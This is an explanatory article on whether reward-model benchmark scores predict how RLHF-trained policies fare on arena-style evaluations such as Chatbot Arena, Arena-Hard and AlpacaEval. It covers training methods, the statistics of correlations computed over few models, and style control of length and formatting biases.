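# Does reward model accuracy on a benchmark predict how well the trained policy does on arena-style evaluations?

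## Reward models, trained policies and arena scores

A reward model scores answers to prompts, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

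A team that wants to train a policy this way first has to choose from dozens of downloadable reward models. The direct way to compare them would be to train one policy with each and see which policy's answers people like best. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) calls a full training run the gold standard but also "prohibitively expensive". So teams use a benchmark instead, which is a fixed set of answers already labeled to show which are better. This works only if the reward model that scores best on the benchmark also produces the policy that wins head-to-head comparisons with other models.

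### What the scores mean

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. They take a copy, swap the part that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference data: prompts with two answers each, one of which a person (or another model) has marked as better. The training uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a rater picks the first answer over the second at

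$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters here. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning on its own, and neither does a comparison of raw scores from two different reward models. The training loss for one pair is

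$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

Reward model benchmarks usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 for the better answer counts the same as a lead of 5. The size of the gap can matter a lot in policy training, which uses the scores themselves.

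*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure than pairwise accuracy for most of its benchmark. Each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one above all three. Guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, which leaves more room between chance and a strong reward model. Best-of-four accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy. If the three comparisons were independent, a reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy would get only 51% of the prompts right (0.8 cubed). They are not independent, because all three involve the same correct answer, so guessing gets 25% rather than 12.5% (0.5 cubed).

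### RewardBench and its Chat Hard category

The first benchmark for reward models came from a team led by the Allen Institute for AI in March 2024. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and sorted them into four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) covers ordinary requests, mostly with a strong model's answer against a much weaker one's.
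- Chat Hard (456 pairs) covers trick questions and answers that differ subtly.
- Safety (740 pairs) checks whether the reward model favours refusals of dangerous requests, and also whether it favours real answers to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code and mathematics against buggy or mistaken versions.

The original overall score also took in a fifth set of older preference data, at half weight.

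Scores in the Chat category were close to the ceiling from the start. Most of the top twenty open models in the 2024 paper scored above 90% there, which is unsurprising because one of its subsets compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a small, early instruction-following model. Scores varied much more on Chat Hard. The overall leader, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard, where several well-regarded reward models scored in the fifties. Chat Hard is therefore the natural category to look at when choosing a reward model for a chatbot.

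About 92% of it comes from LLMBar, a test for language models that act as judges. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar from 419 pairs in which one answer does what the instruction asks and the other does not. For 319 of those pairs, they looked for wrong answers that seem good. One method was to find a similar but different instruction in the same dataset and use a polished answer to it as the wrong answer to the original. They then showed each candidate pair, in both orders, to four judges based on ChatGPT and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct, which left pairs that ChatGPT often got wrong in 2023. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and repaired them where needed.

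One pair shows the idea. The instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The correct answer reads, in full, "96". The wrong answer is a fluent couple of sentences on how to find the surface area of any cube, ending in the formula 6s², and it never gets to a number. (The small model that wrote the correct answer had originally put 144. The researchers fixed it.)

The table shows the accuracy of two models from the RewardBench paper on each of Chat Hard's sources. Starling-RM-34B is an ordinary reward model. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chat model that Lambert and colleagues used as a reward model by computing scores from its word probabilities.

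| Source of pairs | Pairs | Where the worse answer comes from | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | A model's answer that GPT-4 rated 5–6, against 7–8 for the better one | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, checked by hand | 91.0% | 71.0% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction | 31.3% | 83.6% |
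| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to an altered instruction by GPT-4 | 39.1% | 62.0% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to be subtly unhelpful | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | The researchers' own construction | 47.8% | 71.7% |
| All of Chat Hard | 456 | | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Qwen wins by 13 points on the overall Chat Hard score, but Starling wins by 20 points or more on the pairs most like everyday chatbot answers (the first two rows). On the plain Chat category, Starling gets 96.9% and Qwen gets 57.3%. Choosing Qwen as a reward model based on Chat Hard alone would therefore be risky. Part of the explanation may be that a model that slightly penalizes long, polished answers scores well on the adversarial pairs without being good at much else. Sampling error also matters. With 456 pairs, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so gaps of two or three points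 between reward models mean little.

Chat Hard's labels also differ from arena votes because Zeng and colleagues marked answers by whether they follow the instruction, not by which one people liked. The labels are much cleaner than those in two earlier datasets that recorded people's preferences. Zeng and colleagues' expert annotators agreed with one another 94% of the time, compared with 66% and 63% in those datasets. However, Zeng and colleagues note that people, like language model judges, often lean towards the wrong answer when it has the more engaging tone. An arena voter who does this would favour the answer that Chat Hard marks as wrong.

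The chat hard accuracy in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and RewardBench's Chat Hard have similar names but use different pairs of answers, so a result on one can't be treated as a result on the other. *RM-Bench* reports a "hard accuracy" for each of its four domains, one of which is chat. This is the share of comparisons a reward model gets right when the wrong answer has the more attractive style, meaning that it is longer or has more formatting. In RewardBench 2, the successor to Chat Hard is called Focus, and the best reward models already score above 95% on it.

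Lambert and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that relating RewardBench scores to usefulness in RLHF was "a crucial next step". They did not present the benchmark as a predictor of training results.

### How a reward model acts on a policy

A reward model can shape a policy's answers in several ways, and they differ in how much they punish its mistakes.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic one. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, the algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the loop repeats for thousands of steps. As Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, write it, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

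$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs.

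PPO trains the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Suppose the reward model gives a small unearned bonus to answers with bullet points. On a benchmark, this might reverse its preference in one pair out of fifty. Under PPO, the policy gets the bonus every time it writes bullet points, so it writes more of them until the KL penalty outweighs the gain. By then, its answers may be so unlike those in the benchmark that benchmark accuracy no longer measures how well the reward model judges them.

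Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model during training. It takes a finished set of prompts with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the reward model's own training loss with a different score in it: how much more likely the answer has become under the new policy than under the reference. (The same trick let Lambert and colleagues put chat models like Qwen on their leaderboard.) A separate reward model comes in when nobody has labelled the pairs. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Mistakes go into the labels, and the policy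 can pick up a taste for bullet points from them. But it cannot keep probing the reward model for more, unless the team repeats the cycle with fresh answers from the updated policy. Many teams do repeat it, and every round brings the procedure closer to PPO.

In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, with no training. In one respect this is the mildest way to use a reward model, since the policy could have written the chosen answer anyway. But a larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer will fool the reward model. If one answer in a hundred does so, a batch of four includes such an answer 4% of the time and a batch of 32 includes one 28% of the time. Frick and colleagues saw this happen on a set of programming problems, where many reward models picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. They also argue that,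 even without training, choosing from 32 answers shifts the distribution of answers about as far as PPO does.

Best-of-N takes far less compute to study than PPO, because every reward model can rank the same stored answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling but only 17 with PPO. This imbalance is typical, so there is more evidence about best-of-N, which involves no training, than about PPO. Best-of-four accuracy also differs from best-of-N sampling, despite the similar name. The benchmark's four answers mostly come from a varied pool of models and include exactly one correct answer, while the N answers in sampling come from a single policy and may all be good or all bad.

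### Arena-style evaluation

The trained policy is judged by its record against other models. The best-known place to get one is Chatbot Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS launched in May 2023. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt and sees answers side by side from two unnamed models that the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad", and learns which models they were only after voting. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted over 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), there were more than 3 million votes.

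The site also uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into an Arena Score. A reward model scores each answer, while the arena gives each language model one rating across all prompts, chosen so that the rating gaps fit the win rates as closely as possible. The scale follows chess ratings, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the decisive votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%.

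Few teams can put every experimental policy before thousands of voters, so researchers built automatic arena-style evaluations judged by a language model. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from Chatbot Arena data. They grouped 200,000 user prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and kept 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. Most of the 500 are technical problems.

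Arena-Hard grades a policy by comparing its answer to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline, which was GPT-4-0314 in the original version. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo in the main set-up, first writes its own solution and then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so that a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because language model judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 1,000 judgments gives the policy's win rate against the baseline. Grading a policy costs about $20.

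AlpacaEval is older and simpler. It has 805 prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and they range from creative writing to programming and general knowledge, according to LLM Stats' *AlpacaEval 2.0*. The first version used GPT-4 as the judge and an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the baseline. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline, according to AlpacaEval's package page. Version 2.0 also offers a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long. AlpacaEval's prompts also appear in RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, where 290 of the 358 pairs in the Chat category use them. Malik and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap, since a benchmark that takes its prompts from the evaluation it is meant to predict may appear to predict the results better than it does.

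By late 2026, some of these evaluations had changed more than others. Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena and then simply Arena, is still active. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for that autumn lists new models such as Gemini 4 Argon on separate leaderboards for text, web development and agents, so anyone citing an "Arena Score" now needs to name the leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package now reweights votes to treat models with few battles fairly. Arena-Hard is on its second version, for which NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit, uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. The project's own version 2 leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 as the judge. AlpacaEval still means version 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, and its official leaderboard file dates from 27 December 2024, according to the software vendor Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. Win rates from different versions or judges are not directly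 comparable, and the studies that compare reward models with arena results mostly used the 2024 versions.

### Predicting a vote and predicting a judge

"Does well on an arena" can therefore mean winning votes from the people who use Chatbot Arena, or winning comparisons judged by one particular language model, as on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena can rank the same policy differently. When AlpacaEval added its length control in March 2024, Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, pointed out in *Evaluations*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that it still ranked Claude 3 Opus below GPT-4, while Chatbot Arena's voters rated them about equal. Lambert suspected that the judge, itself a version of GPT-4, caused the difference.

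Judges also make systematic errors, some of them on the kinds of pairs that Chat Hard covers. When Zeng and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to pick the better answer, it got 93.5% of the natural LLMBar pairs right but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Judges based on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial set. A reward model that handled those pairs perfectly would steer its policy towards the terse "96", and a judge that made the same errors as GPT-4 did in 2023 would sometimes mark the policy down for it. Conversely, a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels may share the judge's preferences, and its policy may then do better on AlpacaEval than it would with human voters.

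A single human vote is noisy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for some older human preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree so often. Averaging over thousands of votes removes most of that noise from an Arena Score, but not the effect of tastes that most voters share, such as a liking for long answers.

General-purpose LLM judges still do not fully capture how people vote, even though they are now much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used in AlpacaEval and the original Arena-Hard. Arena has trained a reward model on millions of its votes to score models faster than people can, and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

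## What a correlation over a few models can show

To find out whether a benchmark predicts arena results, researchers use each of several reward models to train a policy or select its answers, then compare the reward models' benchmark scores with the policies' scores. They usually report the result as a correlation coefficient. The number of reward models tends to be small because each one can require a training run. RM-Bench used four, the study by Frick and colleagues used nine, and RewardBench 2 used 17 in its PPO experiments.

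### Three coefficients

Suppose a team has five reward models, trains a policy with each, and gets these invented results (rank 1 is the lowest):

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Policy's win rate | Accuracy rank | Win rate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 74% | 46% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 78% | 43% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 82% | 55% | 4 | 5 |
| E | 86% | 51% | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

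$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The mean accuracy is 78 and the mean win rate is 47. Model A is 8 points below the mean accuracy and 7 below the mean win rate, so it contributes 8 × 7 = 56 to the numerator of r. The other four models contribute 4, 0, 32 and 32, for a total of 124. The squared deviations sum to 160 for accuracy and 146 for win rate, so r = 124/√(160 × 146) = 0.81.

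Spearman's rho is the same calculation on the ranks. When there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Model A's ranks agree and the other four are each off by one, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's tau measures how often two measures put pairs of models in the same order. Here, eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two (B with C, D with E) are in opposite orders, so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Tau is the easiest coefficient to interpret when choosing a reward model, because a value of 0.60 means that the better of two reward models scores higher on the benchmark in 80% of pairs.

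The same five models therefore give 0.81, 0.80 or 0.60, depending on the coefficient. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language model benchmarks and found that Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau. A rule such as "0.8 counts as strong" therefore has to name the coefficient. Rank correlations are usually safer with very few models. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation ratings, switched from Pearson to Kendall because one of its comparisons had only seven systems.

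### Counting the orderings

If a benchmark had no relation to policy quality, every ordering of the policies would be equally likely. An exact permutation test counts how many of all possible orderings agree with the benchmark at least as well as the observed one.

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a benchmark unrelated to arena performance has a 1/24 chance (0.042) of ranking them perfectly. A two-sided test also counts the exact reverse ranking, which doubles the probability to 0.083, so no rank correlation over four models can reach two-sided significance at 0.05. A perfect ranking would pass a one-sided test, but that test is fair only if the researchers committed to the direction beforehand. Pearson's r can also pass its standard test with four models if it exceeds 0.95, but that test assumes normally distributed scores, and four points are too few to check that assumption.

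Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers rho to 0.90. Lane counts five orderings with a rho of at least 0.90 in *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, which gives a two-sided p-value of 10/120, or 0.083. For models A to E, with a rho of 0.80, it is 16/120, or 0.13.

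A few points can still be good evidence if the relationship is strong enough. *Permutation tests for experimental data* describes an economics experiment with six sessions of a game, each with a different penalty for making the higher claim. Claims fell as the penalty rose, with r = −0.87, and only 3 of the 720 possible orderings gave a correlation that negative.

### Intervals and power

Significance only rules out a correlation of zero. A confidence interval is more useful, and the standard one comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin, and converts back:

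$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}, \qquad r = \tanh z$$

For r = 0.7, z is 0.867. With nine models the margin is 1.96/√6 = 0.800, so z runs from 0.067 to 1.667 and r from 0.07 to 0.93. The table also lists the smallest rank correlations that reach two-sided significance at 0.05. These come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* and its companion table for Kendall's tau.

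| Models | 95% interval for r = 0.7 | Smallest significant rho | Smallest significant tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 | none | none |
| 9 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.700 | 0.556 |
| 17 | 0.33 to 0.88 | 0.488 | 0.368 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.279 | 0.192 |

If r is 0.7 across four models, the true correlation could be almost anything. Even with nine models, the same r could come from a nearly useless benchmark or an excellent one.

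Many papers compute an interval by resampling only the test prompts, which leaves out most of the uncertainty. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested this on automatic scores for text summaries. They split the summarization systems and the documents into halves, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The correlation in the second half is noisy too, so a reasonable target is about 83% rather than 95%. Across three datasets, Fisher's interval contained the second correlation 72–87% of the time, compared with 58–70% for resampling only the documents and 82–98% for resampling both systems and documents. In one of those datasets, with 16 systems, resampling both gave an interval for tau of −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a widely used word-overlap score,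 which means ROUGE-2 might have ranked anywhere from under a tenth to just over half of the pairs of systems wrongly.

Fisher's scale also shows how many models a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true r of 0.5 at the two-sided 0.05 level, the number is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.549}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 29$$

where 0.549 is 0.5 on Fisher's scale. UC Davis Health gives the same figure in a worked example about heart disease. Nine models would detect such a correlation only about 27% of the time, and 17 models about 54%, so a non-significant result from either is weak evidence against a benchmark. The significant results have a problem of their own. With nine models, rho has to come out at 0.70 or more to count, so a true correlation of 0.5 gets noticed only when luck has exaggerated it.

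Showing that one benchmark predicts better than another takes even more models. On Fisher's scale, correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 are as far apart as 0 and 0.5, a gap that counts as large by the convention in *Testing the Magnitude of Correlations Across Experimental Conditions*. Because both correlations are uncertain, the variance of their difference is twice that of a single correlation, and detecting the gap takes about 55 models in each of two independent groups.

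Researchers more often compare two benchmarks on the same reward models. The two correlations then share some of their error, so they need a different test, which may require fewer models. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, provide software for both cases. They also warn against the common shortcut of concluding that one correlation is larger because it is significant and the other is not. With nine models, a rho of 0.70 is significant and a rho of 0.68 is not, but that is no reason to choose one benchmark over the other.

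### Extreme models and narrow ranges

If four decent reward models have accuracies of 80, 82, 84 and 86, and their policies win 50%, 47%, 53% and 48% of comparisons, all three coefficients are exactly zero. Adding one terrible reward model, with an accuracy of 55 and a policy that wins 20%, raises Pearson's r to 0.97. Spearman's rho rises only to 0.50, because it uses only ranks and the bad model can rank no lower than last.

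Statisticians call this leverage, and it happens with real data. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compared automatic scores with human ratings of translation systems. Across 22 English–German systems, the automatic score YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. Without two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01. An outlier can also hide a relationship. For Gujarati–English, dropping one of eleven systems moved YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82. YiSi-2 did spot the bad English–German systems, which is why its correlation was high. But a similar result for a reward model benchmark wouldn't help a team that has already ruled out the bad reward models choose among the rest.

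Such a team has the reverse problem, because its reward models differ little in accuracy. Suppose each extra point of benchmark accuracy adds one point to the policy's win rate on average, and unrelated influences scatter the win rates with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the reward models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is 10/√(10² + 5²) = 0.89. If the models all come from the top of the leaderboard and the standard deviation is 2 points, the expected correlation falls to 2/√(2² + 5²) = 0.37, even though an extra point of accuracy still predicts the same gain in win rate.

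Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern among language model benchmarks, which agreed less on groups of models with adjacent ranks than on random groups of the same size. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result for ordinary benchmarks used to predict which language models would make good reward models. Developers want to know which models are best, but some benchmarks with correlations of 0.8 or more did much less well at identifying the top models.

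A poor correlation among the top few systems is weak evidence, though, because swapping one system can reverse it. Mathur and colleagues slid a window of four systems along the German–English ranking. The correlation between BLEU, the traditional translation score, and human scores was +1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

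### Noise on both sides

Measurement error usually pulls a correlation towards zero. If R is a measure's reliability, meaning the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences, and the errors on the two sides are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If the true correlation is 0.8, and reliability is 0.9 for the benchmark and 0.5 for the policy results, we should expect an observed correlation of about 0.54.

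The reliability of benchmark scores depends on how much the reward models in the study differ. Chat Hard scores have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so their reliability is 0.95 among reward models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.63 among more similar models with a standard deviation of 3 points. A narrow range of true scores therefore lowers the observed correlation both directly and by making the scores less reliable.

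More test data makes the estimated correlation more precise, sometimes without new human judgments. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) computed the automatic scores on the full test set instead of only the documents that people had judged, which narrowed the confidence intervals. More data does not correct errors that the benchmark and the arena-style evaluation share. If the same language model labels one and judges the other, its mistakes can raise the correlation.

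Policy results also vary with the random seed used in training, even when the reward model is the same. Testing one finished policy on more prompts does not reduce this variation. Suppose reward model F produces policies that win 52% of the time on average and G produces policies that win 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. A comparison of one run each would rank G above F 24% of the time. Averaging five runs of each cuts this to 6%.

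Not every reward model needs five runs. Suppose a team has 20 runs to use, the true correlation is 0.8, the benchmark is noise-free, and a single run has a reliability of 0.5. Twenty reward models with one run each should give a correlation of about 0.57, which is 2.6 standard errors from zero on Fisher's scale. Ten with two runs each should give a higher correlation, about 0.65, but only 2.1 standard errors from zero. In this example, it is better to test more reward models than to repeat every run, as long as the team repeats a few to measure the noise.

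### Counting the same model many times

A study with five reward models might test each policy on six tasks and plot 30 points. A policy that does well on one task will often do well on the others, so the 30 points may hold little more information than five. If r is 0.5, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.73 with n = 30, but −0.68 to 0.96 with n = 5. A permutation test can account for the dependence between tasks by shuffling whole models, keeping each model's six results together, which leaves 120 possible orderings.

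Related models cause a milder version of the same problem, because five reward models fine-tuned from one base model with slightly different data are not five independent tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which examined RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench among others, chose its 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or above. Size alone can also produce a correlation, if larger reward models both score higher on the benchmark and produce better policies. With five small and five large reward models, researchers can remove the difference between the sizes from the test by shuffling the policy results only within each size, which leaves 120 × 120 = 14,400 arrangements.

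Prompts can also be related. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that models' results on different prompts in a benchmark tend to be correlated, and that accounting for this can change how the models rank. The 2.3-point error for Chat Hard assumes independent pairs, so it may well be too small.

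### The best of many metrics

A reward model benchmark gives an overall score and a score for each category, and there may be several ways to compute each. If 20 of these scores are unrelated to policy quality and to one another, the chance that at least one still correlates significantly with policy quality at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A paper that reports only that correlation will look convincing even though the correlation arose by chance.

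The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 metrics the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. With nine reward models, meeting it takes a rho of about 0.9. With five, even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.017, which is too high once there are four metrics. The correction is too strict when the metrics overlap heavily, as categories and overall scores do. A better check is to pick the best metric on one set of reward models and test it on another.

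Researchers can also choose which evaluation the benchmark is supposed to predict. Perlitz and colleagues found that, over 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2.0 had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure how good a chatbot is.

### What a sound report would contain

The most useful thing a study can publish is the full list of reward models, with both scores, the base model and the training data for each. Readers can then plot the scores, spot an extreme model and recompute the results. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models from the whole range of quality and reporting separate results for groups of close competitors. These rules, combined with a pooled reference benchmark and a better way of judging what counts as high agreement, cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. *LLM Persuasion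 Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) followed the advice on the number of models and used 15. It puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so 15 models are enough to tell strong agreement from none but not much more.

Researchers should report the coefficient with an interval that accounts for the choice of models as well as prompts, and list every metric they tried. They should also compare the coefficient with a higher baseline than zero. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between AI benchmarks is 0.73, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. For reward models, a fair baseline would be a simple predictor such as size. If size predicts the policies' win rates as well as the benchmark does, the correlation does not justify using the benchmark.

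In the five-model example, a developer who chose the reward model with the highest benchmark score would pick E, whose policy wins 51% of the time. That is 4 percentage points below the best policy, D's, which wins 55%, but 4 points above the average of the five.

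## Style control in arena scores

A bias shared by a benchmark and an arena-style evaluation can inflate the correlation between them. The most likely such bias is a preference for long, heavily formatted answers. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how well a language model would do if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

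Chatbot Arena's version comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post that set out to explain why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Style control adds one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers in that battle, and γ is how much voters reward that difference. The regression estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

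LMSYS used four style features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold passages. To calculate z for each feature, LMSYS first divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation.

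Suppose a verbose model A and a terse model B compete in 1,000 battles. A's answer is twice as long as B's in 800 of them, a gap we assume equals one standard deviation. The two answers are equally long in the other 200.

| Battles | z | A's wins | A's win rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice as long (800) | 1 | 432 | 54% | 0.16 |
| Equal length (200) | 0 | 96 | 48% | −0.08 |
| All (1,000) | | 528 | 52.8% | 0.11 |

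Without style control, A leads by 0.11 in log odds, or about 19 points on the Arena scale. With style control, the strength difference must equal the log odds in the battles of equal length, which is −0.08, so A trails by 14 points. The coefficient γ is the difference in log odds between the two groups of battles, 0.24.

On the real leaderboard, γ is the same for every pair of models. LMSYS's estimate for length was 0.249, so if two models are equally strong, voters choose an answer that is one standard deviation longer about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were far smaller. However, when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. A style coefficient can include the effect of anything that is correlated with the feature but missing from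 the regression.

The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Across the 20 models that LMSYS listed, the rankings with and without style control have a Spearman correlation of about 0.76. A benchmark that predicted one ranking perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.76 with the other.

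### Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval

Arena-Hard uses the same regression, with the judge's verdicts in place of votes. Since every comparison is against the same baseline, the regression estimates the effect of style from how the two answers' differences in length and formatting vary between prompts.

AlpacaEval's adjustment is a few months older and works differently. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the log odds that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on prompt x as

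$$\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{length})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x$$

The θ terms are the strengths of the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, and the tanh function flattens it, so a huge gap in length counts for little more than a large one. In the last term, d_x is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how much that difficulty affects each model. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts.

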